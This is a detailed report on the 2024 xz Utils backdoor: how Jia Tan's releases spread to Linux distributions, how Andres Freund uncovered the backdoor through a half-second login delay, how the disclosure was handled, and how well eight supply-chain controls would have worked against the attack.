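Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February, and Gentoo users began reporting crashes the same day. Cox thinks a genuine bug in the new ifunc code caused the crashes, since Gentoo's sshd did not load liblzma. Jia Tan fixed the bug on 5 March.

On 27 February Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones at Red Hat to get the new version of xz into Fedora 40. Jones (2024) recalled the emails as "very insistent", but maintainers often encourage distributions to take a new version. Fedora built the new xz for releases 40 and 41.

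On 4 March Red Hat's systems began to report errors caused by the backdoor itself. The errors came from Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for misuse of memory, and pointed to _get_cpuid, where the backdoor began. According to Freund, the injected code relied on an arrangement of data in memory that some configurations did not have. Jones saw the errors in his own projects too, and Fedora's developers told Jia Tan about them.

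Because the errors seemed to involve ifunc, Fedora rebuilt xz with ifunc switched off. This stopped the errors and also disabled the backdoor, which nobody at Fedora knew existed.

On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls a misdirection, "but an effective one". A Valgrind developer who discussed Freund's report on a FreeBSD forum said that programmers almost always dismiss such errors as false alarms, as Jia Tan did, and are usually wrong. The next day Jia Tan made the real repair by replacing the two malicious test files. According to the commit message, the originals contained random data from Jia Tan's own machine, and the new ones used a constant seed so that people could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1 followed within hours.

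Version 5.6.1 also made the backdoor easier to update. Its long script could search the test directory for new files with certain markers and run any code they contained. No such files existed yet, but the attacker could have made the next update by adding a test file instead of finding another reason to replace old ones. Jia Tan also removed function names from the object file and added a proper test that used the corrupt file.

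The same release contained a separate piece of sabotage. Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts what a running program can do, which limits the damage from a flaw in the program. Before using it, xz's build compiles a test program to check whether the system supports it. In a commit dated 26 February, whose message described a fix to this check, Jia Tan put a stray full stop at the start of a line. The test program could then never compile, so the build always treated Landlock as missing.

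In the discussion of Freund's report, Loganaden Velvindron pointed out the change, which Collin had already fixed. The commit lists Collin as the person who merged it, and Cox thinks he probably missed the full stop. The purpose of the full stop is unclear. Landlock protected the xz command and had nothing to do with sshd. The full stop was in the files for CMake, a newer build system that xz also supports, whereas the backdoor depended on Autotools. It may have been preparation for a different attack.

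In late March the requests to distributions resumed. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to take version 5.6.1, and several other accounts with no history supported the request. Debian did so two days later. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take it too, saying that it fixed the Valgrind errors. Freund reported the backdoor privately the same day. Collin had meanwhile proposed listing Jia Tan with him as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no bad intent by Collin, but the position would have helped the attacker.

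By then the compromised versions were in Debian's unstable, testing and experimental editions, Fedora Rawhide (the future version 41), the Fedora 40 beta, Kali and Arch, according to Datadog's *The XZ Utils backdoor (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024). The compromised versions never reached Ubuntu. Arch had the files but does not build Debian or RPM packages, so the script would have stopped on Arch. Fedora 40 had kept 5.6.0 with ifunc off because the beta was already frozen. Rawhide moved to 5.6.1 and turned ifunc back on because Jia Tan had apparently solved the problem.

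### Did a change to systemd hurry the attacker?

The backdoor could reach sshd only while libsystemd, a systemd library that some distributions had added to sshd, loaded liblzma. Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek explained why it did in a thread that Kofler (2024) started on a Fedora mailing list. systemd can compress its log files in several formats, and its developers want every new version to read old logs. libsystemd loaded the compression libraries every time, even for sshd, which didn't need them. This had seemed harmless because the libraries were small and didn't depend on any others.

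On 29 February the GitHub user teknoraver proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, and systemd's developers merged the change on 5 March. After the change, libsystemd would load a compression library only when a program used a feature that needed it, which sshd never did. Petr Menšík objected in the Fedora thread that loading libraries on demand also hides them from the tools that list a program's dependencies.

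The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has suggested that the attacker knew of this change and sped up the schedule. The dates give this idea only limited support. Jia Tan released 5.6.0 five days before teknoraver proposed the change, so the proposal cannot have prompted the release. According to teknoraver, the change belonged to a series meant to slim down libsystemd. An attacker who followed systemd closely could have seen two mentions of it in late January. But the backdoor was in development before Collin renamed the source file on 11 January, and someone who wanted to get it into the spring releases of Fedora and Ubuntu would have had to publish at about this time anyway.

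The conjecture fits March better. A change to systemd reaches users only after systemd publishes a new version and each distribution adopts it, so anyone who knew about the merge would have wanted the backdoor in as many distributions as possible before then. Version 5.6.1 came four days after the merge and shows some signs of haste. It checks five times in a row that it is running on Linux, then once more in the long script, where a typing error makes the check useless. But the release also came five days after the Valgrind reports, which could have exposed the whole operation and would have been reason enough to hurry even if the attacker had never heard of the systemd change.

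### What a reviewer could have seen

Someone who read the repository in February 2024 would have found new binary test files in a directory that already held many, and a correct addition to a list of ignored files. The best clue in the repository was probably the stray full stop, because it was in readable text. The replacement of two test files on 9 March was also slightly odd, but it came with an explanation.

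A packager who opened the tarball had more evidence to work with, because it contained the altered build script in plain text. The script looked suspicious when read closely. Cox notes, for example, that one of its variables has "prefix" in its name but holds the end of a file name. It was hard to know, though, which of the many generated files to read. Jones thought it very unlikely that Fedora would have found the problem even after days of inspecting the tarball. Comparing the script with the standard copy would have been much quicker than reading it.

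Collin had made such a comparison once, when Jia Tan prepared version 5.4.5 and Collin noticed that the archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had used the wrong command, but Jia Tan would not admit to it, even though that would have ended the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. A similar comparison for 5.6.0 would have revealed the altered build script.

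An automatic scanner would probably have done worse than a person. Bachmeyer argues that the attacker had hidden the later stages so well that no scanner could plausibly find them. Before Freund, people who ran Valgrind had the best evidence, because its errors named the function where the backdoor began. They rightly reported the errors to the maintainer, Jia Tan, who was the attacker.

The backdoor was harder to hide in the compiled library than in the source. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the machine code of a clean liblzma with that of version 5.6.0. GPT-5 flagged one new function as anomalous for a compression library and recommended a deeper review for malicious or vulnerable behaviour. It also pointed to a write to a calculated memory address just before the code queried the processor. The backdoor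 took control through this write. GPT-5 may have learned about xz in training, since it came out more than a year after the attack became public, but the features it flagged were in the code. In early 2024, distributions did not routinely compare compiled libraries this way.

The administrator of an infected server would have had the least evidence of the backdoor. The logs were normal, an external scan found nothing, and sshd worked as usual, except that logins took half a second longer.

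## March 2024: how a half-second delay exposed the backdoor

Andres Freund started looking because sshd, the login server, was using too much processor time on a machine that should have been idle. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he explained that he measured the half-second delay only later, when he needed a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was running. The popular version, in which the delay came first, has survived, and Mastronardi's book of July 2026 opens with a slow login.

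### A noisy benchmark

Freund develops PostgreSQL, an open source database, and much of his work is on its speed. In March 2024 he was checking that a colleague's patch, part of a project to make the database better at reading from disk, did not slow down queries whose data was already in memory. The slowdown had fallen to 1 or 2 per cent, so small disturbances could distort his measurements. In Oxide and Friends (2024), a podcast interview that is the fullest account of the discovery, he said that repeated runs varied too much for his liking. He checked what else the machine was doing and saw sshd processes that briefly used a lot of processor time and then vanished.

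The machine was connected directly to the internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in. These attempts had wrong usernames and failed at once, so they should have used almost no processing power. He benchmarked for several hours before deciding to investigate. He told NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* that he was annoyed at first because he was trying to do something else.

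He ran a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. sshd was spending most of its time in liblzma, the xz library, although it had no reason to compress anything. The profiler also could not show names for most of the functions responsible, which it normally can.

After an hour or so, the problem began to seem familiar to Freund. In late February, a day or so after xz 5.6.0 entered Debian's unstable edition, his automated tests of PostgreSQL had begun to show errors from Valgrind, the memory-checking tool. According to The New York Times' *Did one guy just stop a huge cyberattack?* (2024), he saw the messages while jet-lagged on a flight back from Germany and made a mental note of them. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he had also started to investigate, but couldn't work out the disguised build steps in the time he had, so he suppressed the warning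 and hoped the next version would fix it. His terminal still had the commands he had typed in February, and names from the old errors matched what he now saw in the profile.

### Half a second as a measuring tool

The problem was hard to reproduce because sshd behaved normally when Freund started it from a terminal, and rebuilding xz sometimes made the fault vanish until the next build. He could test for it by timing a login. In his report, a failed login from the same machine took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards. The connecting program used the same amount of processor time in both cases, so it must have spent the extra half second waiting for the server.

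He then found that he could reproduce the delay without logging in. Asking sshd to print its help text took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds without it, and he could switch between the two by changing one setting.

The entire delay occurred before sshd reached the first line of its own code, while the backdoor searched the symbol tables. To keep function names out of the file, where a text search could have found them, the backdoor used a disguised lookup that took several processor cycles for each character of every symbol it examined. The search ran again at every login attempt, and the disguised lookup made it slow enough to notice.

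Freund thinks the attacker could easily have avoided the delay. The backdoor looked up far more names at start-up than it needed to, and could have left most of them until later. Freund guessed on the podcast Oxide and Friends that less experienced people had overused techniques that someone more skilled had built for them, which would explain why such careful work had such a basic flaw.

Ordinary debuggers were unreliable because the backdoor detected some of them. Freund instead used a feature of Intel processors that records the exact path a program takes. He compared a run with the backdoor active to one with it inactive and found where they diverged. By the time he published his report, he had traced the attack to the function that checks signatures during a login, though he had not worked out what the attacker would need to send.

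### Whose code was it?

Freund at first blamed Debian. He had built xz from the snapshot that GitHub automatically generates from the xz repository, and the problem was gone. But Debian's packaging repository contained the malicious line, because the packager imported the release tarballs into it. The obvious explanations were a dishonest packager or a break-in, and Freund sent Debian's security team a preliminary report.

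Freund then checked the tarball that the xz project itself had published and found the same line. The repository's history showed who had added the two test files that the line used, and that they were added less than a day before the release. No test used the files, which Freund had already found odd.

Freund would normally have told the project's security contact, but that contact was Jia Tan. Freund feared that a warning would prompt the attacker to break into every vulnerable machine they could find. Someone replied to Freund's first public warning on the social network Mastodon by pointing out that Jia Tan had just added a policy to the Java version of xz asking people to report security problems privately.

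### One day of secrecy

On 28 March, a few days after he became sure that something was wrong, Freund wrote to a private mailing list where distributions prepare security fixes before announcing them. Red Hat gave the backdoor its official identifier, CVE-2024-3094, and one of the distributions told CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Some members of the list wanted to publish immediately. Solar Designer, the pseudonymous security specialist who runs it, suggested waiting one day so that distributions could quietly restore a clean version first. Nobody knew how the attacker would react, and it seemed better to have fewer machines exposed before the news came out. According to Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094*, Fedora 40 received a clean version at 04:33 UTC on 29 March, and Rawhide, Fedora's development edition, received one at 15:21. Freund published his report at 15:51.

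Even this delay had critics, who argued that the attacker already knew about the backdoor, so secrecy hid it only from defenders. Marc Deslauriers of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, replied that immediate publication can leave users more exposed, with no remedy available. Freund also preferred a short delay because he worried that other criminals would work out how to use the backdoor. He could not have known that this danger did not exist, because researchers took several more days to establish that only the holder of one private key could use the backdoor. The delay was very short by the list's usual standards. Issues reported in March 2024 stayed secret for 7.23 days on average, according to statistics from Openwall, which hosts the list.

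The fix was simple because clean older versions of xz existed. But packaging systems normally treat a lower version number as out of date, so Debian had to call its replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1". Debian also stopped building packages on 30 March while it reinstalled its build machines, in case the malicious code had affected them. GitHub disabled the xz repository for several days. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* points out that this made it harder for the public to investigate.

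### How far it had spread

The backdoored versions had reached these editions, according to the distributions' own notices, Cox's timeline and TechTarget's *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack*:

| Edition | When it carried the backdoored versions |
|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 26 February to 28 March |
| Debian testing | From 5 March |
| Fedora Rawhide | Until 29 March |
| Fedora 40 pre-release | From about 2 March, through the test updates that pre-releases receive by default |
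| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March |
| Kali | 26 to 28 March |
| Arch | 24 February to 28 March, but the backdoor was never active |

The backdoor did not reach the main stable Linux releases. Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, wrote that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE's enterprise edition, Amazon Linux and Ubuntu's releases were also unaffected. Nobody knows how many organisations had installed one of the affected editions.

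It is less clear whether the backdoor worked in Fedora 40. In *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users* (2024), Red Hat identified two builds that contained the affected library but thought the backdoor had not taken effect in them. Fedora contributors disagreed in comments on Fedora's notice, writing that people who updated between about 2 and 6 March, before Fedora rebuilt xz with ifunc disabled, might have received a working backdoor.

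Debian's and Red Hat's next stable releases were further off than some accounts suggest. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) says the discovery came weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have incorporated the code. Fedora Magazine gives two or three months, because Fedora 40 was about to become the starting point for the next major version of Red Hat's enterprise system. But that version came out only in May 2025, and Debian's next stable release in August 2025. By then both would probably have had the newer systemd, which no longer gave the backdoor a route into sshd, and the attacker would have needed to find another. Ubuntu was in more immediate danger because its next long-term release was due in April 2024, and Jia Tan was still asking Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1 on the day Freund reported the backdoor.

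### Was it luck?

On the day of the disclosure, Freund wrote on the news site LWN that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences". In other years he would have been reviewing code in March instead of measuring speed. His machine's server processor had fairly slow cores, and he had switched off its automatic speed boost to get steadier results, which made the spikes longer. He had also disabled password logins. Otherwise he might have assumed that sshd was busy with encryption.

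The version number mattered too. Freund analysed xz 5.6.0, but Debian moved to 5.6.1 on 27 March, a day before he alerted the other distributions. He is not sure he would have solved the problem with 5.6.1, which fixed the Valgrind errors and removed the telltale function names. Above all, the attacker could have made the search faster in a later release, reducing the delay.

But discovery was more likely than a list like this suggests, because the list covers only the way Freund found the backdoor. Other people could have found it in other ways, and some had already come across its effects. Red Hat's systems had been reporting Valgrind errors since 4 March. Fedora had recently begun to compile its packages with frame pointers, which make programs easier to profile but slightly slower, and Freund compiled his tests the same way. As he understands it, the errors arose because the backdoor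 was written for a memory layout without frame pointers. When he reread his Valgrind report from February, he thought it would have been enough to reveal the problem.

Pre-release editions exist so that some people run into faults before everyone else does, and that happened here. Openness also helped. Omkhar Arasaratnam, then head of the Open Source Security Foundation, argued that it allowed people to find, report and fix the backdoor quickly. Freund worked on neither xz nor OpenSSH, but he could rebuild the library, compare the tarball with the repository and look up who had added each file. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report slow logins to the supplier. Still, openness had not stopped the attacker from publishing the code, and Freund believes Jia Tan could have put all of it in the repository without anyone noticing.

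Freund also gives some credit to the locking of the table of function addresses, a security measure he used to dislike because it slightly slows every program start. It forced the backdoor to do complicated work very early, when it was easier to notice, though it did not stop the attacker. Freund now thinks such obstacles are more valuable than he had believed, because working around them makes an attack easier to detect.

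These conditions all contributed to the discovery in March:

| Condition | Luck or institutions? |
|---|---|
| Experienced developers were running the new xz before its stable release | Institutions: distributions publish pre-release editions for this purpose |
| The backdoor caused memory errors | Partly both: the attacker made a mistake, and projects ran Valgrind routinely |
| The backdoor was slow | Mostly luck: the attacker could have avoided it |
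| Freund was measuring tiny differences on an idle machine that strangers were trying to log in to | Luck in the timing, though careful benchmarking is normal in his job |
| The same person saw both the memory errors and the processor use | Luck |
| Freund could spend days on someone else's software | Partly both: Microsoft paid him to work on open source, but nobody had assigned him this |
| He could trace the fault to its author | Institutions: the source, the packages and their history were public |
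| Distributions could remove the code within about a day | Institutions: they already had a private list and older versions to return to |

The institutions were good at producing warning signs and at responding once someone understood them, but much worse at getting anyone to follow up a warning. Fedora's developers had reported the errors to Jia Tan and accepted the fix, and Freund had suppressed the warning he saw because he was short of time. Both were reasonable responses to what looked like an ordinary bug. After the disclosure, Mark W. (2024) urged Valgrind users to investigate every such error, but few projects have the staff to do that. Freund came back to the problem only because he happened to run into a second symptom.

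Luck therefore probably had more influence on when someone found the backdoor than on whether anyone would. Freund is unsure how long it might have lasted. He doubts it would have lasted years, since someone would eventually have looked into the processor use. But if the attacker had cut the delay to a few milliseconds, he thinks the most realistic way to find the backdoor would have been to investigate a break-in that used it.

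## April 2024 to 2026: who did it, and which checks would have caught it

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Mastronardi, who last updated *Half a Second* in July 2026, could not name the attacker and argues that we may never know who it was. Collin, who worked with Jia Tan for about two years, has said little about the attacker's identity. His statement covers access, signatures and releases, and in it he tells reporters that he won't reply until his planned article is out.

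In review notes completed in May 2024, Collin described more of what it was like to work with Jia Tan. Jia Tan twice pressed for changes that Collin resisted, and Collin wrote of both that "eventually I gave in". They also disagreed about how long people who reported a security flaw should keep it secret. Collin thought 21 to 30 days would be enough, but Jia Tan wanted to keep the limit at 90. None of this reveals who Jia Tan was, and an honest but stubborn colleague could have done the same.

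### Clues in the timestamps

Every commit records a time and a time zone, normally taken from the settings of the computer that made it. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, the documentation for a tool that looks for odd patterns in contributors' activity, counts 450 commits by Jia Tan. Of these, 441 carry the time zone of China and Singapore, eight hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC+8). Six carry UTC+3 and three carry UTC+2.

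Alejandro Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, suspected that the exceptions dated from visits to an intelligence agency. Joey Hess (2024), under the same title, replied that Collin had committed many of these changes himself, apparently after receiving them by email, which could have altered the dates. Two days later Colomar found a mistake in the analysis. The recent UTC+2 dates seemed to come from Jia Tan reapplying Collin's commits with a setting that copies the original date. Vegard Nossum, another participant, called the oddities "normal boring maintainer edits". Collin's notes also give ordinary explanations, such as Collin or Jia Tan putting a commit in the other's name with permission.

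The dates themselves support Collin. He lives in Finland, which is at UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer, and all the exceptions fit that pattern. Defected lists two time zone shifts that happened too quickly for anyone to have flown between the zones. One starts from a timestamp of 17:09:10 on 12 February 2024, and a listing of the xz history printed by Kekäläinen shows a change by Collin at exactly that second, so Jia Tan had probably just handled Collin's work.

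The hours at which Jia Tan committed code are a slightly better clue than the time zone, because setting a false time zone takes one command but keeping false working hours for two years is tedious. About 85 per cent of the commits fall in the five hours after noon UTC, which is 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China but afternoon in eastern Europe. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) agrees that these times make little sense for someone in East Asia, but it rejects the theory that Jia Tan was working at UTC+2 or UTC+3 and suggests that more than one developer was involved. The hours would also fit a volunteer in China who had a day job, or anyone who wanted to be online at the same time as a maintainer in Finland.

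### Was it a state?

In *Techies vs spies*, an essay published the day after the disclosure, security researcher Michał Zalewski argued that the backdoor looked like the work of paid professionals, quite possibly funded by a state. He reasoned that someone with this much skill and patience could easily get a well-paid job without risking prison, and that criminal hackers tend to want quick rewards. Lins and colleagues also speculated that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was responsible.

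In Security Conversations' *Costin Raiu joins the XZ Utils backdoor investigation* (2024), Raiu, who specialises in tracing the origins of malware, named three known hacking groups as suspects: North Korea's Lazarus, China's APT41 and Russia's APT29. They serve three different governments, so the list mostly shows how little the evidence narrows down who was responsible. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that the care and time involved were "abnormally sophisticated" but that there was no indication yet of who was behind it.

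The backdoor's design doesn't establish who was behind it. Only the holder of one private key could use it, which would suit an intelligence service that wanted access to foreign servers without exposing its own country's servers to everyone else, but would also suit a criminal who planned to sell access. The amount of work involved doesn't establish it either. Some 450 commits in two years is a part-time job, and a company that sells hacking tools could have afforded several people to do it. Zalewski's argument is a strong reason to rule out a lone hobbyist, but a much weaker reason to rule out a business.

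The attacker still seems most likely to have been a state or someone working for one, because few others would wait more than two years for access to servers in general, with no specific theft planned. No public evidence shows which state. Lins and colleagues suggest criminal prosecution as a deterrent, but prosecutors would need to identify a defendant, and the paper notes that the law is not usually applied to intelligence services.

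### Eight controls

We assess whether each control would have stopped the attack, exposed it or done nothing. Our answers apply only to the attack as Jia Tan built it, because an attacker who expected a particular control would have planned around it.

| Control | Effect on the xz attack |
|---|---|
| Two-person approval of code changes | Might have exposed the test files, but did not cover the altered build script |
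| Signed releases | None, because the signatures were valid |
| Building from the repository | Would have stopped it |
| Comparing the tarball with the repository | Could have exposed it, if someone had picked out one bad file among dozens of legitimate extras |
| Reproducible builds | None in their usual form; building from two sources would have exposed it |
| Malware scanning | Probably none |
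| Keeping unneeded libraries out of sshd | Would have stopped it |
| Monitoring contributors' behaviour | Might have flagged Jia Tan, along with honest people |

### A second pair of eyes

Collin already reviewed much of Jia Tan's code, but Jia Tan did not have to wait for him. According to his notes, he fixed a memory leak, reverted one change and spotted an error that another had introduced. Two-person approval would have stopped a faulty change that got into the main version in May 2023 because Collin's comments in the chat arrived slightly too late.

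Its effect on the malicious test files is less certain. Jia Tan committed them directly, without a pull request. Kekäläinen thinks only another xz developer could have noticed the problem, which was that the files arrived without any test code that used them. That could only have been Collin, who sometimes missed things, apparently including the stray full stop that disabled Landlock.

The altered build script was outside the repository, so a rule about merging code would not have applied to it. A second person would have had to approve the release as well, preferably by building the tarball independently. Even then, Hans Jansen could have sent a few more good patches and volunteered to be that second person. Lins and colleagues contrast xz with the Tor anonymity network, where a majority of a small, hand-picked group who know each other personally must agree on which machines belong to it.

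In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran the best-known experiment on whether reviewers catch deliberately harmful patches. They used false identities to send small patches to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The patches appeared to fix minor faults but were meant to introduce serious ones. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), they concluded that such an attack was practical, and said they had stopped the patches before any harmful code entered the kernel.

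Kernel developers objected to being experimented on without their consent. In April 2021, after another researcher at the university sent a series of faulty patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and disputed the result, concluding that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment. It also organised a review of 435 earlier commits from the university and found the great majority correct.

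Even by the researchers' account, the experiment involved only a handful of patches, too few to estimate how often reviewers miss a harmful one. The patches came from strangers, so the experiment did not test whether people review a trusted colleague's patches less carefully, which matters more for xz. The kernel also has many more reviewers than xz had.

### Signatures and identities

Signatures did not stop Jia Tan, who was authorized to sign releases. Lins and colleagues propose adding a transparency log, a public record of every release that nobody can alter without being noticed. A maintainer who watched the log would notice a release published with their stolen key, but Jia Tan's releases would have looked normal in it.

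Checking who is behind a key is a separate control that might have helped. Debian already requires something like it of its own developers, who meet in person and show identity documents before others sign their keys. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could ask for a digital proof of identity when they promote a contributor to maintainer. They also note that attackers can steal an identity or bribe or blackmail its owner, and that publishing real names would endanger people who write privacy software under hostile governments. An intelligence service can presumably also supply a convincing passport. An identity check would have made the attack harder and perhaps left investigators a trail, but it would not reliably have kept Jia Tan out.

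### The repository, the tarball and the finished library

The script that set off the backdoor was only in the tarball, so a distribution that built xz from the repository would have got a library without the backdoor. Building from the repository is the simplest technical fix, but Debian's developers disagreed about how much it would have helped. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would have put the script in the repository too. The reply was that more developers now build and test from the repository, so someone might have noticed it there. Both arguments are probably right, because the attacker would have had to hide everything where more people look, but those people might still have missed it.

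Lins and colleagues found that in 2024 only 10 of about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on used the automatic snapshot of the repository. They could not establish the exact origin of the code in another nine.

Sometimes a practical obstacle keeps a distribution from building from a snapshot. Packagers for the NixOS distribution usually prefer snapshots, so Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, was surprised that it had shipped the malicious tarball. It did so because xz is among the first programs NixOS builds. Building xz from a snapshot requires the tool Autoconf, which itself requires xz to build. The tarball avoids this circular dependency because its author has already run Autoconf.

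Comparing the tarball with the repository would also have turned up many legitimate differences. When Kekäläinen compared them for xz 5.8.1, released in April 2025, the tarball had dozens of extra files. One was a configuration script of 26,434 lines. Another was a clean, legitimate copy of build-to-host.m4, the file in which Jia Tan had hidden the trigger. Kekäläinen concludes that a diligent Debian packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor, and Open Source Security (2025), a podcast that interviewed him, calls it "a nearly impossible attack to detect".

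That is fair for a person reading files, but less so for a program. Other Debian packages contained standard copies of build-to-host.m4. Kekäläinen considers checking against them an insane amount of extra work, but a program could do it for every package at once with little effort. A project can also make its tarballs reproducible, as PostgreSQL's developers have, so anyone can rebuild them from the repository and check that they match. This check would have flagged the altered script in xz.

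Reproducible builds as distributions normally use them would not have caught the backdoor, because the malicious tarball would have produced the same backdoored library every time. Malka proposes building xz twice, once from the tarball and once from the repository, and comparing the two libraries. Differences in documentation or build files don't matter as long as the compiled code is identical.

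Malka tried this on version 5.6.1 and at first found no difference, because the backdoor was not active on NixOS. After he set a variable that made the build look like an RPM package, the libraries differed. The one from the tarball was 258 kilobytes and contained the telltale _get_cpuid function, while the other was 210 kilobytes. Malka admits that the check would therefore have missed the backdoor on NixOS itself. But it would very likely have exposed the backdoor on Debian or Fedora, if their builds of xz were reproducible too.

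The method works only if rebuilding the same source gives identical output. Malka rebuilt NixOS's basic set of tools as it stood on 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. xz was reproducible every time, but for 12 of the dates one or two other packages were not. The method also cannot detect a backdoor that is entirely in the repository, since both builds would contain it.

### Scanning for malware

Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions and tested six scanning tools. Only one of the five distributions, Wolfi, actively scanned its packages. In one test, the researchers gave the tools 30 examples of known malicious source code and more than 1,700 projects that they assumed were harmless:

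| Tool | Malicious examples flagged | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22 of 30 | 59 of 1,855 |
| Malcontent | 16 of 30 | 934 of 1,856 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 29 of 30 | 1,046 of 1,775 |

OSS-Detect-Backdoor missed almost no malware, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless projects, so its alerts were weak evidence of malware. Wolfi uses Malcontent differently, looking only at new alerts when a package changes. Vu and colleagues tested this approach by inserting malware into one version of each of ten projects. Malcontent raised an alert for four of the ten infected updates and eight of the 30 harmless ones. Three of the researchers were affiliated with the company behind Wolfi and Malcontent, so they had no obvious reason to make the tool look bad.

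Much of the malware in these tests was simple, such as code that contacts a remote server or collects information about the user. The xz attacker hid the machine code in a compressed test file under several layers of obfuscation, so the scanners would presumably have done worse on it. Malcontent's developers have since added rules that detect the xz backdoor, which helps against copies but not against new attacks.

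### Less code inside sshd

Removing the unneeded libraries from sshd would have taken little effort and stopped this attack without anyone having to suspect Jia Tan. It would also have protected sshd from ordinary bugs in those libraries.

Lins and colleagues suggest going further and running libraries such as liblzma in a sandbox, as a separate process with few permissions. Android and the main web browsers already do this with risky components. Code in a separate process could not have changed sshd's table of functions. The main obstacle is that developers have to design each sandbox by hand. Even with a sandbox, the attacker would still have controlled a library that many other programs use, including the tools that install software on Debian and Fedora, and so might have had another route to full control.

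### Watching the contributors

The last approach is to look for suspicious people instead of suspicious code. Defected counts each contributor's time zone changes and flags anyone with more than two. In the xz repository it flagged three people: Collin with 36 changes, Jia Tan with 14, and Jonathan Nieder, an occasional contributor, with four. Collin, who had the highest count, was the victim of the attack, and Nieder was also innocent. Flagging Jia Tan was correct, but probably by accident, since Jia Tan's odd time zones seem to have come from handling Collin's commits.

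Welsh and colleagues propose a more ambitious system that would map which files each contributor changes, who communicates with whom, and how friendly or hostile the messages are, and then track how the map changes. One list, S_R, would contain files linked to people whose relationships have shifted by more than a set threshold. A second, S_I, would contain files over which someone's influence, measured by lines added and deleted, has grown beyond another threshold. The system would select the files on both lists (S_R ∩ S_I) for intensive testing.

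This is a sensible way to decide where to spend limited effort, and xz might well have qualified for it. Jia Tan's influence over the code rose while strangers were putting pressure on Collin. But the same would happen in any project where users are complaining and a capable newcomer takes over from a tired maintainer, and that change is usually good for the project. Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that related methods can produce many false alarms, that data on real attacks is sparse and that researchers lack a realistic test bed. They have not yet tested whether their system works.

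The false alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100,000 contributors are malicious, and that a tool catches nine of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the honest ones. About 1,000 of the 1,009 people it flagged would be honest volunteers. Quietly testing their code more thoroughly would do them no harm, but treating them as suspects could drive away the people small projects most need.

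### What has changed since

Developers quickly adopted the narrow fixes. Debian's sshd no longer loads libsystemd. Collin removed ifunc from xz, published clean releases on 29 May 2024, and now signs the releases himself again. He left the malicious files in the repository's history, where they are harmless without the script from the tarball. He is also open to proper replacements for some of them, if each comes with the program that generates it. Lins and colleagues recommend this for test files in general, because a reviewer can read a program but not binary data.

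The broader controls have made less progress. Kekäläinen found in 2025 that Debian still did not require packagers to use a version-controlled repository, and that important packages such as Bash had none. Even where a repository existed, packagers sometimes uploaded new versions without recording the changes in it. Debian's tag2upload service, which builds the upload directly from the repository, was becoming more popular but remained optional. Debian also had no automatic check that the source code in a package matched what the original project had published. Kekäläinen has proposed that Debian's developers review each other's changes more often, but most still package software alone.

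The maintainers whom Vu and colleagues interviewed all saw xz as a turning point, yet they all opposed identity checks, which they thought would clash with their communities' norms and might not work anyway. They were also sceptical of scanning, mainly because of its cost and the work of going through all the alerts. Some thought the big distributions' slow release schedule was itself a defence because it gives people time to notice problems, and it did give Freund time to find the backdoor.

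Money has also been slow to reach xz. Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers have more time for review and are more expensive to bribe. In January 2025 Collin opened an account on Liberapay, a donation site, but he does not accept donations from people in Finland because of Finnish law on collecting money.

Some copies of the backdoor are still online. In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported finding it in 35 container images, which are ready-made copies of a system that developers use as a base for their own software. The images were on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing them. Some were old Debian development images, and others were built on those, so the backdoor spread to them without any further action by the attacker. Debian's maintainers chose to keep their images online as historical artefacts. The danger is small, because an attacker would need the private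 key and a container that was running sshd and reachable over the network, which few containers are. Binarly still thought it an unnecessary risk to leave the images where anyone could download one by mistake.

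## 2014 to 2026: long infiltrations and insider tampering at technology and AI companies

The value of these controls depends on how often someone like Jia Tan turns up. Nobody keeps a count, and an attacker who succeeds has no reason to tell anyone. The only evidence is a few cases that companies, courts and software foundations have made public. Many involve theft, and most of the known tampering cases were much shorter than the xz operation.

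### Recruits, takeovers and false employees

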